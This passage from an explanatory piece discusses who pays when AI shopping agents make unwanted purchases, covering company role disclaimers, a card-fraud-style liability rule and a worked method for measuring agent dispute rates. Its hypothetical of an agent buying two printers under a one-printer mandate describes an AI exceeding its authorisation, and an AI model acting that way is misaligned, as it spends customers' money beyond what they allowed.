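The company can influence who bears the cost by how it describes its role. Greenwood and Stern explain that it could act as the user's legal agent or as an independent contractor, or say that it only provides infrastructure and that users take every action themselves. A company that wants to avoid paying will prefer to call itself infrastructure, but courts may not accept that. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarizes an analysis by lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit, who expect courts to scrutinize such disclaimers when a company designed or controlled the agent. The lawyers also point out that a contract between an agent's developer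 and a shop doesn't bind the shop's customers.

Credit card fraud rules could be a model for changing these incentives. Because the law limits what cardholders pay for fraud, banks and shops bear most of the losses and have good reason to invest in detecting it. Lawmakers or card networks could adopt a similar rule for agents. If a signed mandate was for one printer and the agent bought two, the agent company would pay for the return. The company could insure itself against such claims, as Greenwood and Stern suggest. The rule would be easy to apply, because the bank would only have to compare two documents. But it wouldn't cover a poor choice of printer or a mandate the app had written badly, and some customers would blame the agent for purchases they merely regretted.

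Card networks could find out how much of this is needed. If payment records show which purchases an agent made, a network can compare their dispute rate with that of purchases the same customers made themselves. If there were 100,000 purchases in each group, 800 disputes over agents' purchases and 500 over customers' own would be far too large a difference to explain by chance. Counting disputes would miss people who returned the goods or gave up, so the network would also have to ask a random sample of customers whether they had wanted what the agent bought.

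Suppose agents make a million purchases and the survey suggests that customers didn't want 20,000 of them. If shops took back 12,000 and banks refunded another 1,000, customers would be left paying for 7,000, or 35% of the mistakes. Desai and Riedl's confidence in returns and chargebacks would then look misplaced, and there would be a strong case for making agent companies pay. If customers were left paying for only 500, a new rule might cost more to run than it saved.
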